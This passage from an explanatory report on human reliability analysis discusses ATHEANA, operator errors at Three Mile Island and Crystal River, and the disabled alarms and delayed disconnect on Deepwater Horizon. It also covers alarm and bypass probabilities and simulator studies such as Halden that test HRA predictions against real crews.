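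Estimating the chance of recovery is just as difficult, and the same document explains why with an event at the Oconee plant in 1991. The reactor was shut down, and staff opened a valve they thought was sealed off. Water drained from the reactor into the bottom of the containment building. A conventional analyst might give the crew a 0.1 chance of missing the first sign of the water loss, 0.003 for the second and 0.1 for each of the next three, which multiply to a 3 in 10 million chance of missing all five. But the crew explained away an alarm as routine, a falling water level as a faulty transmitter and another alarm as an effect of washing down. They took about 23 minutes to check the line they had opened. Each sign was easy to dismiss for somebody who already believed the valve was sealed off, so the five chances were far from independent.

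The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, reviewed the method in a 1999 letter, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"*. It approved of the search for misleading situations but thought the quantification "still needs significant development". It worried that the amount of work would deter analysts, and noted that ATHEANA's developers had adopted HEART without adapting it. It also objected to the term "error-forcing context", because the document defined the term as a situation that makes error likely but also allowed for error-forcing contexts that don't.

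The NRC later developed a more formal procedure for collecting expert estimates, which the 2007 guide describes. Experts discuss the situation together, each estimate a probability, and then agree on one. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the agreed probability is still a judgement.

### Would ATHEANA have found Three Mile Island?

One of the NRC's worked examples describes almost the same accident. The analysts begin with a small pipe leak and use guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to imagine how the signs could differ from what a crew expects. They use "no" to imagine a leak that doesn't look like one, and so come to consider a leak at the top of the pressurizer. They estimate that such a misleading leak would occur about once in 1,900 years at a given plant, and that 1 crew in 10 would interrupt the injection. HEART gives a probability of about 0.22 for the same action,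 with a range of 0.08 to 0.5.

Without outside help, a crew would damage the core this way about once in 19,000 years. The analysts reduce this estimate a hundredfold because they expect the plant's technical support team to miss the problem only 1 time in 100. That may be reasonable for a modern plant. But at Three Mile Island, the superintendent of technical support arrived 45 minutes into the accident, recognised that a high level with low pressure was very unusual, and still didn't get the injection restored.

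The example is a poor test of foresight because the analysts had Three Mile Island in mind when they wrote it. A fairer test is to imagine a team using ATHEANA in 1978. The easiest step would have been identifying a small leak as a scenario to analyze, because the Reactor Safety Study had shown that small leaks were much more likely than large ones. The Kemeny Commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

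The team would also have needed to know that the level would rise. The record of the Davis-Besse event showed this, and the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer had worked it out. But if the team had asked Babcock & Wilcox's trainers, the kind of experts ATHEANA prefers, the trainers would probably have said that cutting the injection was correct. They might have predicted the crew's behaviour accurately without seeing any danger in it.

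A team that did get the physics right could have made a large difference to the risk estimate. Suppose that a misleading leak occurs once in 400 reactor-years. If an analyst treats cutting the injection as a slip with a probability of 0.001, it leads to an accident once in 400,000 reactor-years. With ATHEANA's starting value of 0.5, the figure is once in 800. (The leak frequency is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that nobody corrects the mistake.)

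The search is still useful even though Three Mile Island is well known, because different equipment can produce the same pattern. At Crystal River in Florida, on 8 December 1991, a spray valve in the pressurizer stuck partly open while its light showed it closed. The pressure fell, and the operators didn't know why. They blocked the automatic start of the emergency systems for six minutes, expecting the problem to end soon. Supervisors told them to remove the block, and injection started. The crew then stopped it for a time because they feared overfilling the pressurizer. A 1995 NRC study counted 14 events in 41 months in which staff at American plants wrongly bypassed or defeated a safety feature.

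### Asking what the operator is afraid of

ATHEANA's search concentrates on how the plant might mislead a crew. Researchers from France, Germany and the Netherlands, who began working together in 1993, paid more attention to the crew's goals. They studied "decision-based unrequired actions", which a person takes on purpose, which the situation doesn't call for, and which make the plant less safe. The definition excludes slips, such as brushing against a switch.

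Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues prefer this term to "error of commission", which also covers doing a required task badly. They collected cases from nuclear plants, including these:

| Plant | What the staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brunsbüttel, 1978 | Blocked the automatic trip while they looked for a steam leak | An important safety function was partly unavailable |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Cut the injection | The core was damaged |
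| Biblis A, 1987 | Opened a test pipe, hoping that the flow would close a stuck valve | Coolant briefly escaped outside the containment building |

In each case the staff were trying to solve a problem. The researchers argue that most methods miss such actions because they model operators as responding to signals, correctly or not, and give too little weight to the operators' own goals. In a study of a German research reactor, analysts had assumed that after a leak the staff would first prepare a backup water supply, but the staff said they would first switch off the blaring alarm and rescue anyone in the reactor hall.

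The Jülich research centre in Germany, a member of the group, had begun to turn this into a method. The analyst compares the failure that the risk assessment covers with the failure that the operator is trying to avoid. At Three Mile Island, the first was a core without enough water and the second was an overfilled pressurizer. Cutting the injection makes a water shortage in the core more likely and overfilling less likely, so a crew that worries mainly about overfilling has a reason to cut it.

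In 1978, this question would have been more likely than ATHEANA's search to identify the dangerous action, because the analyst wouldn't have needed to know that boiling could raise the level. The fear of going solid was obvious from the certification exam and the 400-inch limit, and the Davis-Besse crew had already acted on it. An analyst who asked operators why they might turn off the injection would probably have heard the answer within minutes. ATHEANA's later guidance includes informal rules of this kind, so the two approaches now overlap.

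The weakness of the European approach is that it could leave an analyst with a long list of plausible actions and no good way to rank them, because operators fear many things, including wrecking a pump, flooding a building and releasing radioactive water. In 1997 the researchers described the Jülich guidelines as a first attempt and concluded that no practical method yet dealt adequately with these actions.

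A plant can use such a list without estimating probabilities. For each automatic safety system, its staff can ask which rule or worry would lead a crew to switch it off, and whether the control room instruments would show the crew when it didn't apply. At Three Mile Island, staff would have identified the rule against going solid and the lack of any direct sign that the water was boiling.

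## Alarms disabled in advance and shutdowns started late

At Three Mile Island, operators cut back a safety system that had already started. On the oil rig Deepwater Horizon, part of the protection was off before the emergency began, and the crew used the rest too late. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig. Eleven people died and 115 escaped. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked into the sea for 87 days.

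### Missing the first signs

BP was responsible for the well, and Transocean owned and ran the rig. The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to seal the well and leave. Heavy drilling mud was helping to hold back the oil and gas, and the crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater. To check that the cement at the bottom would hold without the mud, they lowered the pressure above the cement and looked for a leak.

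The test gave contradictory readings, with no pressure or flow on one line into the well but 1,400 pounds per square inch on the drill pipe. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the crew wrongly attributed this to a "bladder effect" and accepted the test shortly before 8 p.m. About an hour later, a BP engineer in Houston told BP's supervisor on the rig that a successful test couldn't give those readings. The supervisor said he was satisfied. The engineer could have looked at the live data but didn't.

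The bureau (BOEMRE), which regulated offshore drilling, gives these times for what followed:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58 | Flow out of the well increases sharply, and the mud tanks gain about 100 barrels in 15 minutes |
| 9:09 | The pumps stop, but the well keeps flowing |
| 9:10 | The crew sends the returning fluid overboard, bypassing a flow meter |
| 9:30 | The driller notices an odd pressure difference and stops the pumps to investigate |
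| 9:42 | The crew realises that the well is flowing, with mud already coming onto the rig floor |
| 9:43 to 9:47 | The crew closes two of the seals on the well |
| 9:48 | Gas alarms go off on the bridge |
| About 10:00 | The general alarm sounds |

John Smith, an expert the investigators hired, thought the crew should have stopped and checked for flow at 8:58. He called the continued flow at 9:09 conclusive, but the crew took another 33 minutes to recognise it.

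Under the time-reliability curve from the earlier examples, with a median response of 5 minutes, only about 1 crew in 1,000 would still not have responded 44 minutes after the first sign. But on 8 March, gas or oil had entered the same well and the crew had missed it for about 30 minutes. Ten of the eleven people on duty that day were on duty again on 20 April. BP never investigated the first event. Two such delays in six weeks suggest that the curve didn't describe this crew. They had accepted the test, so they believed the well was sealed, and more time didn't correct that belief.

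Several people could see the readings, including the driller, the engineers on shore and a mudlogger, a contractor who watched for flow. Their judgments weren't independent, because they all relied on the same test. The crew was also moving so much mud between tanks that the mudlogger couldn't properly measure how much was coming out of the well. He was worried about this and could have ordered the work to stop, but testified that he "just didn't think of it at the time".

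The senior drilling supervisor was away from the drill floor, partly because he was showing BP and Transocean executives around. He later testified that he would otherwise have stayed there. In *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011), published on the mariners' website gCaptain, Rob Almeida and John Konrad dispute that the visit made a difference. They write that one of the executives noticed something odd and offered help, but a member of the drill crew was confident of handling it. If so, the crew's confidence was a bigger problem than the visit.

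### When stopping no longer helped

The main way to stop the flow was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed. To keep gas off the rig, the crew had to close it before the gas passed it, because nothing on the seabed could stop gas already in the riser, the pipe that led from the preventer up to the rig.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reports that when the crew finally used the blowout preventer, the first seal they closed leaked. The second shut off the flow from below, but it closed a few minutes too late to stop the gas and oil already above it, which kept rising and exploded at the surface.

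The crew also had to decide where to send what was coming up. They chose a device that separates gas from mud, which is suitable for small amounts. The flow overwhelmed it, and gas spread over the deck. They could have used a line that discharges over the side. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) concluded that this might have kept most of the gas away from the rig, although enough could still have leaked from the riser to cause an explosion. gCaptain suggests that the crew may have wanted to keep oil out of the sea and not realised how bad the blowout was. BOEMRE found that Transocean's manual didn't make clear which route to use when the size of the flow was unknown.

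### The minute on the bridge

According to BOEMRE, the first explosion came between 30 seconds and a minute after the first gas alarm. The Coast Guard puts both at about 9:50. The two officers on duty on the bridge normally used the rig's thrusters to keep it over the well. About 20 gas alarms lit up in magenta, the colour for the highest concentration.

The gas detectors were set up only to warn the officers. Someone then had to sound the general alarm, which sends everyone to their emergency stations, and shut down the engines, which could ignite the gas if left running. The rig's procedure called for the general alarm once two gas detectors had gone off, but the officer at the controls sounded it only after an explosion. She had been answering calls from the drill floor and the engine control room, and testified that "it was a lot to take in."

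If crews took a median of 1 minute to respond to such an alarm, with the same spread of 0.7 as before, half of them would be too late with 1 minute available, and 84% would be too late with 30 seconds. A better officer might have responded in time, but a design that depends on someone reacting this fast will usually fail.

Detectors in the engines' air intakes could have shut the engines down automatically, but nobody had set them up to do so. The officer testified that she hadn't been trained to shut the engines down and knew of no procedure that required it. The Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But the engines also powered the thrusters, and without thrusters the rig could have drifted while still attached to the well, damaging the riser.

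gCaptain defends leaving the engines running for this reason, and adds that a shutdown would have disabled the fire pumps. That is a reasonable argument, but it defends a decision that nobody seems to have made. The officer didn't weigh drifting against an explosion in those few seconds. She also didn't tell the engine control room about the gas when its staff called, and a warning wouldn't have put the rig's position at risk. (The engine control room had a panel that repeated the bridge's alarms, so it isn't clear why its staff had to ask.)

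Better training might have helped with both tasks. Fire drills on the rig took place at the same time every Sunday, people who were busy drilling were excused, and blowout drills were never combined with an evacuation. Transocean's own risk assessment for the rig had listed a blowout as a major hazard, so gCaptain makes a weak comparison when it argues that crews can't train for everything and jokes about a collision with a submarine.

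### Who could order the disconnect

The last resort was the emergency disconnect. It closes blades in the blowout preventer that are supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, then releases the rig so it can move away. BOEMRE found no evidence that anyone on the drill floor tried it. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, the first attempt came from the bridge, about 7 minutes after the fire started.

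According to the Coast Guard's reconstruction, the supervisor responsible for the seabed equipment reached the bridge and told the captain that he was disconnecting. The captain told him to calm down and said they weren't. The seabed equipment supervisor went to the panel anyway and pushed the button after BP's supervisor told him to go ahead. About five minutes later, Transocean's installation manager arrived. The captain asked him for permission to disconnect, got it, and passed on the order, then learned that the button had already been pushed.

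The installation manager was in charge of the rig while it was attached to a well. The captain was in charge when it was travelling and was supposed to take over in any emergency, but nobody announced a handover that night. The Coast Guard traced the split command to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, and found that the captain didn't know he had the authority to disconnect. BOEMRE notes that Transocean's well control manual gave the captain no defined part in the decision. An expert witness told its investigators that a captain would rely on the drill floor crew to tell him when to disconnect. The crew working there were dead or missing by the time the captain had to decide.

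The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) covers the same delay. According to Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, the captain was responsible for not disconnecting in time, which he failed to do because of confusion over who was in charge. The judge made some allowance for the pressure. *Part III* of the retrospective contrasts Transocean's limited time to react with BP's misconduct, which took place over a longer period and left BP time to consider its choices.

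The argument over permission probably changed nothing, because the button no longer worked. The panel lit up as if the disconnect were in progress, but the supervisor saw that there was no hydraulic pressure. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council think the explosion or fire had destroyed the cables to the seabed. A separate system should then have closed the blades automatically. It may have failed because of a weak battery and a wiring fault, though both causes are disputed. When the blades did close, they didn't cut all the way through the pipe.

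A successful disconnect after the explosions might have saved the rig and greatly reduced the spill, but it wouldn't have saved the 11 people who died, because the gas was already above the preventer. The deaths are therefore mainly connected to what people did or failed to do before 9:49, and to a design that relied so heavily on them. Damaged and faulty equipment explains much more of the spill than of the deaths.

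### What "inhibited" meant

In July 2010 Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the alarm system had been "inhibited". Claims Journal (2010) quotes him as saying that managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports that the system had been inhibited for a year and that Williams had complained repeatedly. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, supervisors told him they had orders to leave it inhibited. Williams was suing Transocean, so he had an interest in the case.

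When an alarm is inhibited, the detector still works, but a detection does not automatically sound the alarm. In WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Williams describes a system that was still monitoring for fire and gas but had its sound and light alarms switched off. Some headlines called the alarm "disabled", which could suggest that the system had stopped monitoring for gas.

Accounts differ somewhat on which alarms were off. The Coast Guard describes certain detectors that would report gas to the control panel without sounding any alarm. BOEMRE and gCaptain describe a break between the panel and the general alarm. gCaptain says smoke or shower steam in places such as the welding shop and the cabins could otherwise set off alarms across the whole rig. *Critical Alarms* (Konrad, 2010) answers "Yes and Yes" to whether the alarms were monitored or inhibited.

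Transocean denied that this was an oversight or a matter of convenience. In a press statement quoted by Fox News, the company said that a person controlled the general alarm and that the bridge monitored hundreds of individual alarms. It also supplied statements from crew members who had heard alarms. These statements don't contradict Williams, because the bridge did receive gas alarms and an officer eventually sounded the general alarm by hand.

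Transocean also claimed that all the individual alarms were in good condition and not bypassed, which is harder to accept. An audit for BP in September 2009 had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The Coast Guard concluded that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or not working on the night of the accident.

Williams thought that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Four of the 11 victims were last seen in the pump room. BOEMRE thought that people there could probably have moved somewhere safer if high gas readings in several compartments had set off the general alarm automatically. But they would have had at most about a minute, and BOEMRE lists the inhibited alarm only as a "possible contributing cause". An automatic general alarm also wouldn't have closed the well or stopped the engines.

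The crew had also bypassed a protection on a control panel for the blowout preventer. The panel stood near the well, in a cabinet that air pressure kept free of gas. If the pressure dropped, the panel was supposed to lose power so that it couldn't cause a spark. Opening the cabinet doors also cut the power, so the crew had switched the feature off. A colleague had told Williams that it had been off for five years and that the whole fleet did the same. A former Transocean engineer denies this in gCaptain's review, saying that he always left his on and that inspectors used to check it. He also suspects that the room around the cabinet had its own pressure protection.

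There was a plausible reason for this bypass. With the feature on, gas near the panel could have cut power to equipment that the crew needed to close the well. In the forum discussion *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, a mariner describes a rig with buttons beside its lifeboats that cut all power. The buttons would be very useful in a gas leak but could leave the rig without propulsion in heavy seas.

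### Why people switch alarms off

As in the earlier shutdown example, most alarms are false when danger is rare, even if the detector is good. Let *r* be the base rate of danger, *h* the chance that the alarm detects a danger, and *f* the chance that it sounds when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rh}{rh+(1-r)f}$$

Suppose there is danger on 1 night in 1,000, the alarm detects it 95% of the time, and it also sounds on 5% of safe nights. In 100,000 nights it would sound 95 times for a real danger and 4,995 times for nothing. Only about 2% of alarms are real. The table shows how this changes if somebody improves the system:

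| Alarm system | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.9% |
| Detects every danger | 2.0% |
| False alarms on 1% of safe nights | 8.7% |
| False alarms on 0.1% of safe nights | 49% |
| Sounds only if two independent detectors agree | 27% |

Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, and so does waiting for a second detector to confirm the first, although the system then misses about 10% of dangers instead of 5%. The second detector also helps less if the same steam or welding smoke reaches both.

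Adding detectors makes the problem worse if any one of them can set off the general alarm. The rig had 27 combustible gas detectors, according to the National Academies. If each gave a false alarm on 1 night in 100, independently of the others, false alarms would wake the crew about every fourth night. Tired people also make mistakes on a drill floor, so the managers' concern was legitimate. But a setting meant for 3 a.m. was still in force before 10 p.m., when many people were awake and working.

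A 2% chance of danger can still justify sounding an alarm, because waking people does far less harm than a fire. But people who hear 50 false alarms for each real one will look for a way to switch the alarm off, and may ignore it if they can't. The National Transportation Safety Board found that before a collision on the Washington subway killed nine people in 2009, controllers were receiving so many alarms about track circuits that they treated them as routine.

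Smoke alarms in homes give more direct evidence. In 2000, Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman published a comparison of two types in Alaskan villages. One type gave more than eight times as many false alarms as the other. After six months, residents had disconnected 19% of that type and 4% of the other. The homes were small and cooking set off many of the alarms, so the figures may not apply to an oil rig, but they suggest that false alarms themselves lead people to disconnect alarms.

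The best-known industrial figure comes from a 2006 report by the federation of German accident insurers, which estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The estimate is old and came from questionnaires, and people have more reason to bypass a guard that slows their work every few minutes than an alarm that rarely sounds. Even so, the true rate would have to be many times lower before an analyst could safely leave bypassing out of the analysis. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for guard interlocks, designers are now expected to look for reasons why workers might want to defeat a guard, and to reduce them.

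### Counting protection that may be off

Reliability analysts usually start from the chance that a working device fails when something calls on it. They also need the chance that somebody has switched it off. If *b* is the chance that the device is off when needed, *q* the chance that it fails when on, and *p* the chance that nobody does its job by hand in time, the total is

$$P = (1-b)\,q + b\,p$$

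If nobody can do the job by hand, *p* is 1. On the Deepwater Horizon, the automatic link was always off, so *b* was 1 and only *p* mattered. With the illustrative response times above, *p* is between 0.5 and 0.84. If an automatic general alarm would fail once in 1,000 demands, inhibiting it would have made a failure to sound the alarm in time at least 500 times as likely.

In many plants *b* comes from maintenance. If workers bypass a device for 8 hours once a month, it is off 1.1% of the time. If they also forget to switch it back on after 3% of these jobs, the basic error probability in Swain's ASEP method, and nobody notices until the next month's work, that adds about 3 percentage points. The device is then off about 4% of the time, some 40 times its 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when on, so a more reliable device would make almost no difference.

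An average over the year can still be misleading, because *b* should be the probability that the device is off when the danger arises. If a device is off for maintenance 10% of the time, but half of all leaks happen during that maintenance, *b* should be 0.5 rather than 0.1.

Bypasses also tend to occur together. A crew that has accepted one bypass may well accept another. If two protections are each off 10% of the time, both are off 1% of the time when the bypasses are independent. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, the second is off 55% of the time when the first is off, so both are off 5.5% of the time. The inhibited alarms and the bypassed cabinet on the Deepwater Horizon fit this pattern of dependence, but one rig is too little evidence to tell how common it is.

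Nuclear risk assessments normally count equipment that is out for maintenance and valves that workers forget to reopen. They are less likely to count a bypass that managers want or tolerate, probably in part because nobody has a record of it and the people who know about it may not want to tell an analyst. Another reason is that equipment analysts may treat a bypass as human behaviour, while human reliability analysts look for errors in carrying out procedures, and a crew that leaves an alarm off on orders is following instructions.

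An analyst can find some bypasses by inspecting the plant. When the auditors visited the Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, the fire and gas panel near the drill floor was displaying faults and an override that made the system there inoperable. The rig's drawings would have shown a working system, and the Coast Guard reports that the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about the problem.

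## How well the predictions match real crews

Predictions about crews are hard to check because real emergencies are so rare. Analysts usually test them in a simulator instead, a full-size control room connected to a computer model of the reactor. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the first major project to compare HRA predictions with what crews did in simulated accidents of the kind that risk assessments cover.

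### The Halden experiment

Fourteen licensed crews from one European plant faced two kinds of accident, each in a basic and a complex version, at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. They didn't know in advance what would happen. Thirteen teams of analysts used written information about the crews, procedures and scenarios to produce 14 sets of predictions. For each task, they estimated the chance of failure and explained what would cause it.

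The analysts made their predictions without seeing how the crews had done, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance hadn't seen the predictions. The analysts did learn the results of the first accident before making predictions for the second.

In the first accident, a tube broke in a steam generator, which let reactor coolant leak into the steam system. The crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the complex version, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube failed. In the second accident, the plant lost all its feedwater, as Davis-Besse did in 1985, and the crew had to start feed-and-bleed.

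| Task | Crews that failed, basic version | Crews that failed, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start feed-and-bleed before the steam generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

"Failed" often means "finished late". For example, every crew eventually found the damaged generator. The last row has only ten crews because simulator problems spoiled the other four crews' runs.

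Another task closely resembled Three Mile Island. Late in the complex version of the first accident, a relief valve kept leaking after the crew had closed it, and they had five minutes to shut a backup valve. For seven crews, the panel showed the relief valve as open, and all seven shut the backup valve in time. For the other seven, it showed the valve as closed, and all seven failed. This shows how much a single false indicator can matter. But the crews had only five minutes, and clearer signs of the leak would have appeared later, so the result doesn't show that the crews that failed would have missed it for two hours.

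### Feed-and-bleed with two false gauges

The procedure required crews to start feed-and-bleed when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, or when the reactor pressure rose too high. In the basic version, the gauges worked and all ten crews started in time, though one only just did.

In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the generators emptied. A crew that followed the level rule literally would never have started. One condensate pump was also a distraction. It was still running, and the procedure told the crew to try to feed the generators with it, but it was too weak to do this before the generators ran dry.

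| What the crews did | Number of crews | When they started feed-and-bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Realised that the gauges were wrong | 1 | In time, with the level at 3% |
| Accidentally raised the reactor pressure, which met the other condition | 2 | In time, with levels at 18% and 12% |
| Suspected the gauges but kept working on the condensate pump | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes after the generators dried out |
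| Looked at the current readings but not at the trend | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 minutes after |
| Displayed the trend but were too busy to analyse it | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes after |

Only one of the three successes came from understanding the problem. In that crew, the reactor operator worked out the real levels and persuaded the shift supervisor to act, but the experts who rated the crews still gave it a low score because it had waited too long after finding the fault. The other two crews succeeded by luck, so the task was probably harder than the seven failures alone suggest.

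In one of the failing crews, the operators suspected that the gauges were wrong, but their supervisor disagreed. The two crews that kept working on the condensate pump behaved much like the supervisor at Davis-Besse, who was waiting for the auxiliary pumps. But these crews were in a simulator and had no real plant to clean up, so reluctance to pay for a long shutdown can't fully explain this kind of delay. A procedure that directs crews to try a cheaper remedy can also keep them busy until it is too late.

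The NRC couldn't separate the effect of the false gauges from that of the work on the pump, because every crew faced both. The crews were also one person short, and at their own plant they practised feed-and-bleed only once every six years.

### What the analysts predicted

Most teams recognised that the complex feed-and-bleed task was hard, and nearly all put the chance of failure above 0.1. Seven of the ten crews failed. If the true chance were 0.1, seven or more failures among ten independent crews would happen only about once in 110,000 experiments. The study's statistical method gives a plausible range of about 0.44 to 0.88, and many predictions were below it.

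The study also asked how likely a crew was to miss a second deadline, 25 minutes after the generators dried out, if it had missed the first. All seven late crews met the second deadline, and here many teams had been too pessimistic. The methods went wrong in different ways:

| Method | How its feed-and-bleed predictions compared with the crews |
|---|---|
| ASEP, used by a Mexican team | Identified many of the real difficulties, but gave a 0.312 chance of missing the second deadline |
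| ASEP with THERP, used by an NRC team | Treated the second deadline as equally easy in both versions, overlooking the false gauges and the weak pump |
| EPRI's decision trees plus its time-reliability curve | Too high, partly because the team added the two results together |
| Decision trees with ASEP, used by a Czech team | Described the second deadline accurately, but gave too high a probability |
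| CREAM, a method that classifies errors by type of thinking | Gave similar probabilities for most tasks, whether easy or hard |
| ATHEANA | Very close, after the team had adjusted its judgement to the results of the first accident |

ATHEANA's success is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works well on crews the analysts haven't seen. Its predictions for the first accident had mostly matched poorly. The team also included a former trainer who could recall how often crews had made similar mistakes, so the success may be due more to that person than to the method.

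The most common mistake was assuming that a crew has little left to work out once it has opened the right procedure. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, trace several bad predictions to this assumption. ASEP lets an analyst leave diagnosis out, which in effect sets the chance of a wrong diagnosis to zero. The Mexican team did this for the first accident and gave crews a 0.025 chance of failing on the leaking valve that the panel showed as closed. All seven crews failed, which would have a probability of about 6 in a trillion if 0.025 were right and the crews were independent.

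In this study, no method's estimates of human error were consistently too high or too low, although ASEP's simplified rules are meant to overestimate error and regulators often assume that some methods do. Using ASEP, the same team was far too optimistic about the valve and too pessimistic about the second feed-and-bleed deadline. An analyst who uses a supposedly conservative method to decide which human actions to ignore could therefore leave out an important one.

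Some teams also understood what would go wrong but didn't estimate a suitable probability for it. Methods such as ATHEANA, which describe how a failure might unfold, generally gave better accounts of what crews would find difficult, but this didn't reliably lead to better probabilities. The predictions were more useful for ranking tasks. Taken together, they mostly gave higher probabilities for the harder tasks in the first accident, though individual methods often got the order wrong.

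### Does one failure lead to another?

The second feed-and-bleed deadline also tests THERP's rules for dependence, which many teams used. All seven crews that missed the first deadline met the second. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven succeeding would be less than 1%. High dependence is therefore very hard to defend here. Moderate dependence is still possible, because it implies at least a 1 in 7 chance of failing again, which gives up to a 34% chance that all seven would succeed.

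The late crews recovered because the situation changed. Once the generators were dry, the level trends became flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges easier to recognise. The experimenters also tripped the condensate pump if a crew had got water flowing from it, which removed that distraction. The NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to new information and less to whether the same crew is working in the same room.

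Time-reliability curves don't cover crews who get stuck on a wrong idea. Extra time helped at Halden because the displays began to look wrong, although one crew met the second deadline by only a minute. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level stayed high and still fit the operators' mistaken idea, so a similar delay helped less.

### Different teams, same method

The Halden teams' predictions for each task differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the first accident and about 10 for the second, even without the highest and lowest predictions. Nearly every team used a different method, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or the people using them caused the disagreement.

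*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up in which more than one team used each method. Nine teams used four methods: ASEP, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and EPRI's combination of decision trees and a time-reliability curve. Four crews from an American plant took part on that plant's training simulator.

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump to protect their seals | 4 of 4 |
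| Isolate a damaged steam generator after feed-and-bleed | 3 of 4 |
| Start feed-and-bleed while a pump falsely appears to be supplying water | 0 of 4 |
| Handle a simple tube rupture | 0 of 3 |

The last row has three crews because of another simulator problem. The feed-and-bleed result isn't directly comparable to Halden's, which looks much worse, because these crews had 45 minutes from the reactor trip and faced different faults.

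According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), the nine teams' predictions for most tasks differed by a factor of 10 to 30. The predictions differed most for the simple tube rupture, by a factor of about 1,000, even though every team correctly called it the easiest task. Two outlying predictions caused much of that spread. Risk assessments contain many easy tasks, so a plant's engineers could reach very different conclusions depending on which analysts they hired.

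Teams using ASEP, ATHEANA or the EPRI combination agreed with one another somewhat better than the teams using SPAR-H, but with only two or three teams per method, this is weak evidence for preferring one. Some of the disagreement had ordinary causes. For the simple tube rupture, only one of the three EPRI teams gave credit for the crew correcting its own mistakes. One team misunderstood the definition of a task. Teams also formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers.

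An analysis can give a reasonable total probability of failure and still be wrong about the cause. One ASEP team's estimate for feed-and-bleed came mostly from the chance that the crew would carry out the action badly, but the hard part was recognising that no water was arriving. A plant that relied on this analysis might relabel its switches without correcting the misleading flow reading.

The NRC and EPRI began developing IDHEAS, the family of methods that includes IDHEAS-ECA, partly to reduce this kind of variation.

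In an earlier study, *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, Gore, Dukelow and colleagues compared ASEP's estimates with results from the simulator exams that American operators take to keep their licences. They found an average bias of about a factor of two, which is good for such a simple method and much better than its worst results at Halden. Both findings can be true because an average over many routine tasks can be nearly right while the estimates for a few unusual ones are badly wrong. An analyst studying emergency shutdowns often most needs to know about the unusual tasks.

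### What a few crews can prove

Suppose that *n* crews attempt a task and none fails. If each has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Crews, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
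|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

All 14 Halden crews succeeded at one routine task, stopping the emergency injection pumps when the plant no longer needed them. That result is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1 in 5, while THERP's nominal figures for such tasks are often below 1 in 100. For the second feed-and-bleed deadline, seven successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%, so this test can't reject the Mexican team's prediction of 31.2%, although it looks too high.

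The NRC used the same statistical method as in its study of Westinghouse trip systems. For no failures in 14 trials, the method gives a 90% range of about 0.01% to 13% for the failure rate. The top is lower than 19% partly because the method gives very low and very high failure rates more initial weight than middling ones. Predictions of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10 would both fit this range.

Small experiments are much better at showing that a prediction is too low. All four American crews failed to protect the pump seals, which made a true failure rate below 47% unlikely, and most of the HRA teams had clearly underestimated it. The studies are strong evidence that HRA can badly underestimate failure rates for difficult tasks, but they can't confirm its low estimates for easy ones.

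These calculations also treat the crews as independent. The 14 Halden crews came from one plant and had presumably learned the same habits, so they are less informative about crews elsewhere than 14 crews from 14 plants would be.

To get more information from so few crews, the researchers also ranked the tasks by difficulty, counting near misses and visible confusion as well as failures. This helped them compare the difficulty of tasks that no crew had failed. The ranking depends partly on judgement, but the researchers based it only on the crews' performance, not the predictions.

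### How realistic is a simulator?

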